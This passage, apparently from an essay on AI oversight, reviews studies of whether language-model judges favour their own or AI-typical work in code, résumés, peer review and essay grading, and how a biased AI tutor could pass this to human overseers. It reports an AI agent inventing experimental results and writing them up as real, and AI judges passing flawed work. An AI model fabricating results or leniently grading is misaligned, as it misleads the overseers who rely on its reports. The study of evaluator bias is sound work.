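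In Pombal and colleagues' LiveCodeBench results, GPT-oss-120B was about six times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, but about nine times as likely to pass failures by GPT-5, another OpenAI model. Self-recognition can't easily explain why it was more lenient towards GPT-5 than towards itself. GPT-5 writes better code, though, so its mistakes may have been harder to spot.

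Models can also apply a criterion differently from people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that ratings of a text's verbosity correlated with its length at 0.87 for model judges and 0.44 for human raters. People seem to judge verbosity only partly by word count, and also by things like how little a text says for its length. This isn't self-preference, but it illustrates how a model could teach a slightly different standard under a familiar name. Asking several models might not reveal the difference, because they may all share it.

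Length also shows how hard it is to tell taste from other causes. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own programs and 5.32 for the longest. The judges may like long programs, or they may find them harder to check, which is the explanation Pombal and colleagues favour.

### Shared mistakes

A judge may also overrate its own work because it can't see the flaws in it. If a model doesn't consider luck when it comments on the lab's 50-question test, it will probably miss that omission when it grades the comment.

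This helps explain why much of the apparent self-preference disappeared under the control used by Roytburg and colleagues. Judges gave other models' wrong answers much of the credit they gave their own. The study also found that a judge's uncertainty on a question it had got wrong was similar whether it was judging its own answer or another model's, with a correlation of 0.85. The difficulty of the question seems to have mattered more than who wrote the answer.

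Models from different companies also overlook some of the same errors. Pombal and colleagues looked at cases in which all twelve models had failed a criterion. The right verdict was always "fail", so agreement above chance meant that judges were wrongly passing the same work. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among five judges from different families was 0.15 for code and 0.31 for simple instructions, though the second figure comes from only 60 cases.

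These are correlated misses, errors that two checkers tend to overlook together, so that the second adds less protection than it seems to. When the five judges decided by majority vote, they still passed GPT-5's failing code about four times as often as failing code by models outside its family. (GPT-5 was one of the five, and its errors may be subtler than most.)

Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they compared a judge's wrong answer only with other models' answers that reached the same wrong conclusion. Shared mistakes therefore can't explain all of the preference, and the rest may come from how the answer was written or argued.

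### What the label says

A judge's score also depends on what a user tells it about the author. In an experiment by Chae and colleagues, judges scored the same story selections higher when they were labelled "your own selection" than when they were labelled as the work of "another language model".

Compared with their earlier scores for unlabeled work, six of the ten judges gave higher scores to work labeled as their own and lower scores to work labeled as another model's. For Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only the increase was clear, and for GPT-5.5, only the decrease was. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but by more when the label named another model.

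Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI-written research proposals, which are closer to what an overseer has to judge. A separate model first rewrote the proposals in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. These effects are small, and the drop in feasibility suggests that the label does more than raise scores generally.

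Labels can't be the main cause of self-preference in ordinary use, because judges usually don't know who wrote the work. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' names, self-preference fell by only about 8%. Label experiments are more useful for showing what a judge does once it believes it has recognised its own work. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on two summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled as their own, but only on one of the two news collections. Llama 2 showed no clear effect.

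A label that says "AI" has the opposite effect. In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 retellings of one trivial story, each in a different style, from the English translation of a book by the French writer Raymond Queneau. They had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which version better matched the intended style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

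| Labels | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped, so that GPT-4's version seems human | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. A second experiment, with stories by 14 different models, found the same kind of bias in AI judges, this time of 25.8 points. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed a human prejudice against machine creativity from their training data. The judges treated the same feature as a strength or a weakness depending on the supposed author.

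So can a model favour AI-typical text and also mark down text labeled as AI? It can, because the features of a text and its label affect the score separately. Suppose a judge adds 1 point for AI-typical organisation and subtracts 1.5 points when the label says that an AI wrote the text. An AI essay and a human essay both deserve a 6, and only the AI essay has the AI-typical organisation. Without labels, the AI essay gets a 7 and the human essay a 6. Once the judge knows which is which, the AI essay drops to 5.5 and loses. (In the Queneau experiment, the models showed no preference either way without labels, so it demonstrates only the effect of the label.)

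The label penalty wouldn't cancel the preference for AI-typical writing. If every essay in a pile is labelled as AI-written, each loses the same 1.5 points, and the most AI-typical ones still score highest. Overseers are often in this position because they know an AI did the work. Suspicion of AI might make them stricter overall, but it wouldn't help them tell sound work from work that merely has the features they have learned to like.

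### What a person could learn from the model

If a model favours an essay because it recognises the essay as its own, it can't teach that preference to a learner, who didn't write the essay. The same is true of a preference caused by the words "your own selection". A learner might come to trust work by the model that taught them, but that would be trust in a familiar source, and they would have to know or guess who the author was.

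A preference for certain features is much easier to pass on than self-recognition. A tutor that favours opening disclaimers can praise them, include them in its model answers and take marks off when they are missing. The learner can then apply this standard to anyone's work without knowing where it came from, even if the model originally used the disclaimers to recognise its own output.

People can't learn a model's word probabilities, but someone who reads a lot of its writing may grow familiar with its phrasing and find it natural. None of these experiments tested whether that familiarity would affect the reader's judgement of research.

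A tutor can also pass on a blind spot without stating it. If the tutor doesn't think to ask whether a result could be luck, it won't set exercises on that question or notice when a learner forgets to ask it. Unless the learner picks up the habit elsewhere, both will then accept the same flawed analysis.

A model's self-preference score is a poor guide to how risky the model would be as a tutor. If GPT-5's leniency towards its own code came entirely from recognising the code as its own, GPT-5 might still teach people to review code well. Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with its own medical answers than with other models', but it could still teach a taste or blind spot that most language models share, which comparisons between models wouldn't reveal.

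## Whether AI evaluators favour AI-written work, research included

Self-preference alone is only a weak argument against AI tutors, because overseers may rarely check work by the model that taught them. The warning depends on a wider preference for AI-typical work, whichever model produced it.

Suppose an AI judge scores three equally good reports, giving 8 to its own, 7.5 to another model's and 6 to a person's. The half-point between the two AI reports is self-preference, and the 1.5 points between the other model's report and the person's are a preference for AI-written work. An experiment that compares only the AI reports will measure the self-preference but not the preference for AI-written work. If it compares only the judge's own report with the person's, it will show a 2-point gap, but researchers won't be able to tell how much comes from each preference.

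Testing whether AI evaluators favour AI-written work in general also requires a measure of quality, because an AI-written report might deserve its higher score, just as some self-preference is justified. Most of the experiments use human opinion as that measure, which is weaker evidence than an answer key.

### Adverts, abstracts and films

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues collected human-written texts about 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had language models write a competing text for each. For the products, GPT-4 reduced the human advert to a list of plain facts, and the models wrote from that list. For the papers, the models read everything except the abstract, then wrote a new abstract of about the same length. For the films, they worked from only the title and year.

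A model then read both texts and recommended which product to choose, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. The AI text was sometimes its own and sometimes another model's. Thirteen research assistants, six for each set, faced the same choices without knowing who had written each text. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the AI-written text.

| Text | People | Language models |
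|---|---|---|
| Product adverts by GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Product adverts by GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts by GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Paper abstracts by GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries by GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Film summaries by GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

Both adverts in a pair describe the same product, so a preference between them can only come from the presentation. Laurito and colleagues treat how often humans preferred the AI text as a rough upper limit on how much preference it deserves, and count anything above that as bias. By that standard, the models' bias towards GPT-4's text is 53 percentage points for products, 17 for papers and 12 for films.

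The product result is the most convincing, because people mostly preferred the human adverts. The result for papers is much less clear. People liked GPT-4's abstracts too, and *AI AI Bias* (2024), an earlier version of the study, called this experiment inconclusive because GPT-4 might write better abstracts. Because the assistants came from an online job board, they may also have missed merits that a specialist would notice, and a model that noticed those merits would look biased.

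Position bias probably hides some of the preference for AI text, even though Laurito and colleagues asked every question in both orders. GPT-4 chose whichever film came first 73% of the time. A judge that picks by position in 80% of cases and picks the AI text in 90% of the rest would choose the AI text only 58% of the time overall. The models are also old, with none dating from later than 2024.

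### Job applications

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) ran a larger experiment with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widely used. They had several models rewrite the short summary at the top of each résumé, based on the rest of the document, and left everything else unchanged. The models then compared pairs of summaries and chose the stronger one.

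Xu and colleagues measure bias as the chance that a model picks its own summary minus the chance that it picks the human one. After they adjusted for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, the five larger models had biases of 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o was the most biased, at 82 points, which means it would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100. The smallest model, with a billion parameters, showed no such bias.

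Those adjustments only approximate quality, so Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to compare summaries. The three models in this check consistently chose their own versions, even when people thought the human summary was better written.

Most of this bias doesn't seem to be self-preference. When the models compared their own summaries with another model's, the preferences were smaller and mixed. After the adjustments, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 points over GPT-4o's and 15.5 over Llama 3.3's, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. The study never had a model choose between another model's summary and a person's, which would have tested this directly. But GPT-4o also strongly preferred its own summaries to people's, so it would presumably choose DeepSeek-V3's over a person's as well.

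Xu and colleagues estimated the practical effect by simulating shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each simulation had five candidates with two résumés each, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by the model doing the screening. The model picked four of the ten résumés. Those with AI-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting.

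Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé reduced the bias, but unevenly. Llama 3.3's fell from 79 points to 30, while DeepSeek-V3's fell only from 72 to 60. A majority vote with two small models that had little bias worked better, leaving a bias of 23 to 30 points. However, two extra voters choosing at random would have halved the bias, so much of this improvement could come from dilution rather than better judgement.

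### AI papers in a simulated conference

A preference for AI-written work is harder to test for in research than in adverts or résumés because experts often disagree about which papers are good. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) mentions experiments at one large machine-learning conference suggesting that about half the accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers. Most studies of AI reviewing use data from another such conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), because it publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers.

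In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated such a conference. They gave an AI agent the keywords from 100 human-written ICLR papers on ten topics, and it wrote a paper to match each one. Other AI agents played three reviewers, the authors who replied to them and the chair who summed up. A paper needed an average score of 6 out of 10 to be accepted.

The AI papers averaged 6.21 and the human papers 5.94. The AI paper scored higher in 66% of pairs and the human paper in 26%. Because so many scores were close to the acceptance threshold, this small difference in averages led to 78% of the AI papers being accepted, compared with 49% of the human papers.

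The AI agent predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them, which would have taken too long, and wrote them up as if they were real. The reviewers had no way of knowing this. Invented results can fit a paper's argument more neatly than real ones, so the AI papers may have had an advantage unrelated to style.

Li and colleagues had people compare the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers most favoured the AI paper. The participants preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI paper in 33.3%. This suggests the AI reviewers were wrong about many of those pairs, but these are also the pairs where a noisy reviewer is most likely to have overrated the AI paper. People might have agreed with the AI reviewers more often on ordinary pairs.

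A second test is better evidence that wording matters. Li and colleagues had a model polish human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. With 40% of the text polished, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, almost as much as the original gap between AI and human papers. In the main simulation, DeepSeek models both wrote the AI papers and reviewed them, which could have introduced self-preference. But the same patterns appeared when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 reviewed the papers.

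The simulated reviewers also seemed biased against critical research. Human papers whose abstracts contained more words about matters like risk, bias and limitations tended to get lower scores. AI papers with more of these words got higher scores, perhaps because the AI wrote about problems in a consistently positive tone. Simulated authors could revise and resubmit rejected papers. The reviewers had accepted every AI paper by the third round, but 5% of the human papers still failed after five revisions, including one that the real ICLR had accepted in 2024.

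This is only a correlation in a small set of papers, and the critical papers may have had other weaknesses. It is still worth testing properly, because much of what an overseer reads is about risks and limitations.

### The same question at real conferences

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for the same preference in more than 125,000 real pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. They counted a text as AI-assisted if its word frequencies suggested that more than 15% of it came from a language model. The average scores at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 were as follows.

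| | Other reviews | AI-assisted reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other papers | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted papers | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores to both AI-assisted papers and others, but AI-assisted papers gained an extra 0.38 points. Adjusting for research area made almost no difference. Sharma and colleagues concluded that most of the extra was not favouritism, even though it looks like it.

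Leniency towards weak papers can produce the same pattern. Suppose AI-assisted reviewers add half a point to every weak paper, whether or not AI helped write it, and nothing to strong ones. If 8 in 10 AI-assisted papers are weak but only 4 in 10 of the others are, the AI-assisted papers gain 0.4 points on average and the others gain 0.2. The 0.2-point difference looks like a preference for AI-assisted papers, although no reviewer has favoured a paper for using AI.

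Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each ICLR paper as a rough guide to its quality. AI-assisted reviews scored the weakest papers about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, but this gap disappeared for better papers. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest.

The researchers then compared reviews of the same paper, using 10,945 papers that had at least one review of each kind. The extra leniency fell from 0.38 points to about 0.10, which was just short of statistical significance. Among accepted papers, the regression showed no significant effect either.

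But leniency towards weak papers can't explain all of the 0.38. Of the papers that Sharma and colleagues sorted by quality for the same-paper comparison, about 52% of the AI-assisted ones were in the weakest group, compared with 27% of the others. Multiplying that 25-percentage-point difference by the extra 0.45 points for weak papers gives about 0.11, which is roughly what remained when each paper was compared with itself. The other 0.27 probably came from differences between the papers. For example, the AI-assisted papers that received AI-assisted reviews might have been better than the ones that didn't.

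Some favouritism may also remain. In a separate analysis of papers of middling quality, AI-assisted papers were still rated about 0.5 points more leniently, a statistically significant difference. The same-paper comparison found no significant effect in that range, but it included only 131 such AI-assisted papers.

Even a clear result would not show which reviewers were at fault. Human reviewers scored weak AI-assisted papers about a point lower than other papers of similar quality. If they were unfairly penalising prose that sounded like AI, the more lenient AI-assisted reviews would be more accurate. There is little evidence on this, although *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) mentions a study in which the acceptance of scientific abstracts did not depend on whether AI had written them.

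### Reviews with no person involved

The AI-assisted reviews at these conferences came from people, who could ignore or change what the model suggested. Sharma and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o review a sample of ICLR papers on its own. It scored AI-assisted papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers did and other papers 1.62 points higher, a difference of about 0.63.

GPT-4o's apparently much stronger favouritism may come from its giving nearly every paper a 6 or a 7. Judged against the human averages in the table above, a reviewer who gave every paper 6.5 without reading it would be 2.35 points too generous to AI-assisted papers and 1.38 points too generous to the others. This reviewer would treat all papers alike, yet would appear to favour AI-assisted papers by 0.97 points, more than GPT-4o did. A failure to tell good papers from bad ones can therefore look like a preference for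 whichever group has more bad papers.

Some other AI reviewers are lenient too, depending on the model. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), which covered 300 ICLR submissions, Gemini gave fairly high scores to some rejected papers. OpenAI's model and Claude scored rejected papers much as people did, but scored the papers the conference chose for talks more harshly than people did.

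The task also matters, because a model that gives generous scores can still be strict when deciding which papers to accept. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the human reviews of 230 papers and asked for a final decision, it accepted only 19%, while the conference had accepted 47%.

### Why the simulation and the field data disagree

The simulated reviewers preferred AI papers outright. At ICLR, a real conference, AI-assisted papers got lower average scores than other papers from both kinds of reviewer. This is partly because the two sets of papers were very different. An AI agent wrote each simulated paper in full and invented convenient results. At ICLR, people did the research and had some AI help with the writing, and less experienced authors may have relied on that help most.

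The two studies also measured different things. Li and colleagues compared an AI paper with a human paper on the same topic, so any difference in quality affected the result. Sharma and colleagues compared two kinds of review, so a preference shared by human and AI-assisted reviewers would not have shown up. Their detection method may also have hidden some of the effect, because it relied on words typical of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and could have missed text from other models.

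Finally, human reviewers decided the scores at the real conference, even when they used AI. The extra leniency was about 0.63 points when GPT-4o reviewed alone and 0.10 when people used AI to help them. People correcting the model may explain some of this gap, but the two samples were different, and the larger figure partly reflects GPT-4o's narrow range of scores.

The field data are better evidence about how AI is affecting conferences, but the simulation is closer to tutoring in one way. Its reviewers worked alone, and an AI tutor usually gives feedback without a human expert to soften or overrule it.

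### Rewriting the same research

A cleaner test changes only how the research is written. Baumann and colleagues had GPT models rewrite 60 ICLR 2026 submissions without adding any experiments, then had AI reviewers score both versions. The rewritten papers scored 0.45 points higher on average on a 10-point scale, across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewer.

GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, as one would expect from self-preference. But Claude's scores also rose more often than they fell, so self-preference probably isn't the whole explanation.

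Baumann and colleagues say that most of the changes were stylistic, in response to the objection that rewriting makes a paper better and a fair reviewer should reward it. The new versions contained more cautious words such as "may" and "suggests", and more emphatic ones such as "robust" and "consistent". Some edits changed more than style, but the researchers describe these as mostly interpretations that the experiments didn't support.

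This answers only part of the objection. The rewriting models had seen the AI reviews of the original papers, so they could fix real problems as well as imitate a style that reviewers like. When Li and colleagues revised AI-written papers in response to AI reviews, human annotators thought 81 of the 174 problems that rewriting could address had improved. So some of the 0.45 points may have been deserved.

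Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, controlled the changes more tightly and used newer reviewers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR papers in both a confident and a cautious style, with instructions to keep the claims and evidence the same. For example, the confident version might say that a problem "poses a clear methodological challenge", and the cautious one that it "appears challenging".

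The reviewers consistently favoured the confident versions. The same AI had written both, so AI authorship can't explain the preference. Another pair of rewrites, imitating native and non-native speakers' English, made much less difference, and the effect varied between models.

The reviewers may have disliked heavy hedging more than they liked confidence. The originals contained 1.5 hedging expressions per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6, which put the cautious versions much further from normal academic writing. Readers can also use hedges to judge how much an author trusts a result. But the confident and cautious versions presented the same evidence, and a good reviewer should mostly judge the evidence.

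Confidence differs from AI-typical style, and the rewritten papers in the study by Baumann and colleagues had more hedging as well as more emphasis. But together, these experiments give good reason to think that wording still affects AI reviewers in 2026. They provide weaker evidence about whether AI reviewers would prefer AI-written research to equally good human research, because there is no agreed way to establish that two different papers are equally good.

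### What AI reviewers look for

AI reviewers also differ from people in what they comment on. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied about 9,000 ICLR 2026 papers, each with one review by a person and one that a detection program had classified as AI-written. They used GPT-4o to sort the strengths and weaknesses in each review into categories.

The human reviewers were 32% more likely to praise a paper's clarity, 58% more likely to criticise it, and 32% more likely to comment on the research's relevance. The AI reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability (whether a method would still work at a larger size). The AI reviews' average score was only slightly higher, at 4.43 compared with 4.13 for the human reviews, so comparing scores alone would reveal little of this difference.

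GPT-4o did the sorting, so some of the gap could reflect how it reads reviews. However, *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* also found differences. AI reviewers more often criticised papers for missing comparisons with existing methods, while human reviewers more often criticised computing costs. Both groups often raised experimental evidence, clarity and novelty, so their standards overlap a good deal.

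In the study by Baumann and colleagues, AI reviewers' scores also correlated more strongly with one another (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). Good reviewers should agree about good papers, so this agreement doesn't prove a shared mistake. But in the real ICLR data, human scores predicted which papers the conference accepted better than AI scores did. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score ranked them correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score.

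The comparison somewhat favours the human reviewers. The people who made the final decisions had read the human reviews. Most ICLR reviews were also written by people, so the human averages probably included more reviews per paper and had less random error. It isn't clear how much of the gap would remain in a fairer test.

The AI reviewers' criteria aren't necessarily worse. Many scientists would like reviewers to pay more attention to reproducibility, and an overseer who did so might catch unreliable results that others miss. But paying too little attention to relevance could do harm. In Anthropic's experiment, the agent that skipped the weak teacher had found a method that was easy to reproduce and probably scalable, but irrelevant to the problem.

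## How a judge's preference could become a tutor's lesson

A model that favours AI-typical work when it grades might not do so when it teaches. A grader only judges finished work, while a tutor also chooses examples, suggests changes and explains ideas. It can draw on textbook knowledge for much of that. A model's preferences can also shift with the task, as GPT-4o's did between scoring conference papers and deciding which to accept.

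No published study appears to have measured a model's preferences as a judge and then looked for the same preferences in its teaching. The evidence for the second premise therefore covers parts of a tutor's job separately, and it is much better for marking than for the other parts.

### Choosing examples

An AI tutor that teaches people to evaluate research will show them examples of good work. If it writes the examples itself, they will read like typical AI writing, even if the tutor has no preference for that style. A learner who sees twenty example reviews with the same structure and the same kinds of caveat may reasonably conclude that good reviews look like that.

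If the tutor picks examples from existing work, a small preference can have a large effect. Suppose it has 100 reviews that all deserve a 7, half of them AI-typical, and it adds half a point to the AI-typical ones. If it shows the learner the ten highest-scoring reviews, all ten will be AI-typical. Real scores vary more, so the effect would be weaker, but picking only the top scorers still exaggerates a small bias.

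A language model's preferences can also shape a tutor before it teaches any students. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) built a test for systems that learn which teaching style suits each student. One model wrote answers in six styles, including those of a rigorous prover and a Socratic guide. A second model played students with various tastes and chose between pairs of answers. Two of the researchers judged 204 of the same pairs, and the second model agreed with them 74% and 73% of the time, slightly more than they agreed with each other.

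That makes the model a fair substitute for a person guessing what a student would like. But Puech and colleagues did not test it against real students' choices or check which style taught best. A developer who used simulated students to tune a tutor could end up with lessons that score well mainly with language models.

### Marking exercises

A judge's bias could carry over to tutoring most directly through grading, because a tutor that marks an exercise is acting as a judge. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), GPT-4.1 marked trial exam essays by Estonian school students out of 27. It gave them 18.2 on average, even when instructed to be strict, while human graders gave them 13.95. GPT-4.1 then wrote 20 essays for the same exam and marked them. Nineteen got full marks and the other got 26. The two human graders had given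 full marks only nine times between them across 764 student essays, and never to the same essay.

No person marked the AI essays, so they may have deserved their scores. GPT-4.1 wrote them with guidance based on the marking criteria, which students could also read. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) had three people score 24 AI essays and six student essays in Korean. The AI essays averaged 18.35 points more out of 100, although the student essays came top or tied for top on creativity and natural phrasing. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people using a rubric can prefer AI essays too.

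A fairer test compares AI marks with human marks for the same AI-written work. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) did this with models' answers to a mathematics olympiad. The AI graders often gave points for wrong or unjustified reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini came closest to the human marks but clearly favoured answers by OpenAI models. Claude 3.7 also favoured them, by 8.1%, while o3-mini, another OpenAI model, gave them 3.7% fewer points. The study compared only AI systems, so it can't show whether AI graders prefer AI work to students' work. The models it tested are also old.

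The closest thing to a direct comparison is an anecdote. Fenollosa, a teacher, describes on his blog how a language model rated reports clearly written with ChatGPT above better ones by his students. He judged the quality himself, and he presumably knew which reports he suspected of being written with ChatGPT.

There is better evidence about which features AI graders reward. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* compared human marks for psychology essays at three British universities with marks from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The AI marks rose with an essay's length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and use of connecting words. These effects were small, but the same features hardly predicted the human marks. A student who learned from the AI marks would have some reason to write longer essays with more complex sentences.

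The AI graders also pushed marks towards the middle. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports that, in the same study of 761 essays, every AI system gave several points more to work that people marked at 50 out of 100, and several points less to work they marked at 75. Researchers at Cardiff University found a similar pattern. A learner who sees weak arguments get middling marks may come to think they are acceptable, so this pattern could make overseers too lenient even though it isn't a preference for AI-typical work.

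### Whether explanations match the marks

A biased score would teach a student little if the tutor's comments didn't match it. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) had six models score more than 5,000 student essays and explain each score. Essays with higher scores generally received more praise and less criticism, although the pattern was irregular for some criteria, such as word choice.

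The prompt asked the models to give a score and justify it in the same reply, so some agreement between the score and the explanation was almost guaranteed. A stricter test would collect scores in one conversation and teaching in another. Still, the result suggests that when a score is skewed, the comments will tend to justify it. For example, the models often gave short, underdeveloped essays higher marks than people did and noted that the essays addressed the question. A learner could take that as a general lesson about what matters in an essay.

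Other biases seem to appear in both judging and tutoring. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which nine models changed the difficulty and framing of their explanations according to a student's background, and separate research in which AI essay scorers picked up clues to background from writing style. But nobody has shown that the models that favour AI-typical work as judges also favour it as teachers.

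### Rewriting drafts

When a tutor rewrites a learner's draft, the learner sees their own ideas in the tutor's style, presented as an improvement. Abdulhai and colleagues studied this with 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each essay came with comments from a human expert and the student's own revision. The researchers had three models revise the first drafts using the comments, then measured how far each revision moved the essay's meaning and in what direction.

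The students' revisions were small and varied. All three models made larger changes, and they moved the essays in much the same direction. Even when the prompt asked for only the necessary corrections, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. Some edits changed the argument. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, added that this would be the case until the country could introduce them efficiently.

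A similar edit could weaken an overseer's judgement. If a learner writes that the lab's two-answer improvement could easily be luck, the tutor might change this to say the result is promising and a larger test would strengthen it. The new sentence sounds more professional, but it turns a reason to doubt the result into a suggestion for future work.

An AI tutor doesn't have to make every draft alike, and its instructions make a difference. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when a model revised 1,375 student essays under three different prompts. The essays became much more alike in how their parts connected, with 70% to 78% less variance. But they became more varied in the range of perspectives they included, and a more specific prompt also made their depth of argument more varied.

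In both studies a model did the rewriting, so neither shows that students learned the new style. Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a model. People who had the model write much of their text produced essays that resembled one another, while those who used it mostly for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without a model. People chose how to use the model, so the two groups may have differed from the start, but a model's advice may well influence people's writing less than its rewriting does.

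### Objections and omissions

A tutor also teaches through the objections it raises. If, like AI reviewers, it comments more on reproducibility and less on relevance, a learner who practises answering those objections will get better at defending the reproducibility of their work but get little practice at defending its relevance.

AI reviewers may also undervalue the kind of work that overseers need to do. In a later version of their conference simulation, Li and colleagues looked at papers whose main contribution was to expose failures, risks or limitations. They paired each with a paper that proposed a new method and had the same score from human reviewers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored the papers that exposed problems 0.475 points lower on a ten-point scale, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.313 points lower.

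This is better evidence than the word counts in the earlier version, because the human scores partly control for quality. A tutor with the same preference might set fewer exercises on finding faults, or treat finding faults as less impressive than inventing a method. But a model that undervalues a paper about failures might still be good at spotting them.

Omissions are the hardest of these problems for a learner to notice. A learner can argue with a bad objection but probably won't notice that a good one is missing. To find omissions, someone would have to compare the tutor's lessons with a list of what experts think an overseer should know.

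### A hundred pairs of arguments

To see how a tutor's preference could affect a learner who copies it, suppose the tutor grades 100 pairs of arguments. Each pair has one sound argument and one unsound one, and exactly one of the two is AI-typical.

| | Sound argument is AI-typical | Sound argument is not AI-typical |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 50 | 50 |
| Tutor picks the sound argument | 95% | 75% |
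| Expected mistakes | 2.5 | 12.5 |

The tutor is right 85% of the time overall. A learner who copies its standard will wrongly prefer the AI-typical argument in 25% of the cases where the other argument is better, and wrongly reject it in 5% of the cases where it is better. In 100 cases split evenly between the two kinds, the learner can expect to make 15 mistakes, of which 12.5 favour AI-typical work.

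If the tutor also marks the learner's practice, the learner will get full marks because their choices match the tutor's. Marking with an independent answer key might not reveal much either if the practice pairs are unbalanced. For example, if the AI-typical argument is the sound one in 80 of 100 pairs, the learner will score 91%, and their weakness on the other 20 will be easy to miss.

Whether this tutor does harm depends on the alternative. Suppose an untrained person picks the sound argument 65% of the time in both groups. They would wrongly prefer AI-typical work 17.5 times, so the biased tutor would still be an improvement. An unbiased tutor with the same 85% accuracy would do better, with 7.5 mistakes in each direction.

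The difference matters more if accepting an unsound argument is worse than rejecting a sound one. Suppose, for simplicity, that every mistake in favour of AI-typical work carries 10 penalty points and every mistake against it carries 1. The untrained person would get 192.5 points, the biased tutor's student 127.5, and the unbiased tutor's student 82.5. The bias makes the training less valuable, but still worth having.

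The 20-point gap between the groups isn't enough to prove a preference, because the second group might contain harder arguments. To find out, someone could rewrite each pair so that the two arguments swap styles but keep their reasoning. If the tutor's mistakes follow the style, it prefers that style, but if it still gets the same arguments wrong, those arguments are probably difficult.

### Whether students change their work

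Real learners respond to feedback from AI, although they don't copy a tutor perfectly. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 354 economics students. Teaching assistants wrote feedback by hand for some students, and for the others they saw AI suggestions that they could use, edit or ignore. The second group produced better revisions, and the gains were larger when the assistants used more of the suggestions. The students had the feedback in front of them as they revised, so the trial shows that they followed it, but not that they adopted its standards for later work.

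Experts respond to AI feedback too. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes an experiment at ICLR in which reviewers could get AI feedback on their reviews. About 27% of them revised their reviews, which became 80 words longer and, according to assessors, more informative. Reviewing papers is closer to an overseer's work than writing a student essay is, although a more informative review doesn't necessarily reach a better verdict.

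Human readers may push students the other way. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme that banned AI-written essays. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that a detection program identified as mainly AI-written. In the two previous years, applicants were about 1.5 percentage points less likely to get in for each such essay they submitted, compared with similar applicants who submitted none. Admissions staff also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected of being AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (Susanto, Woo and colleagues, 2026) found that human experts tended to give lower ratings to student compositions with more AI assistance.

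An AI grader might give a student credit for work that a human grader would mark down. Unless the student also learns from people, they may never discover the disagreement and ask which grader is right.

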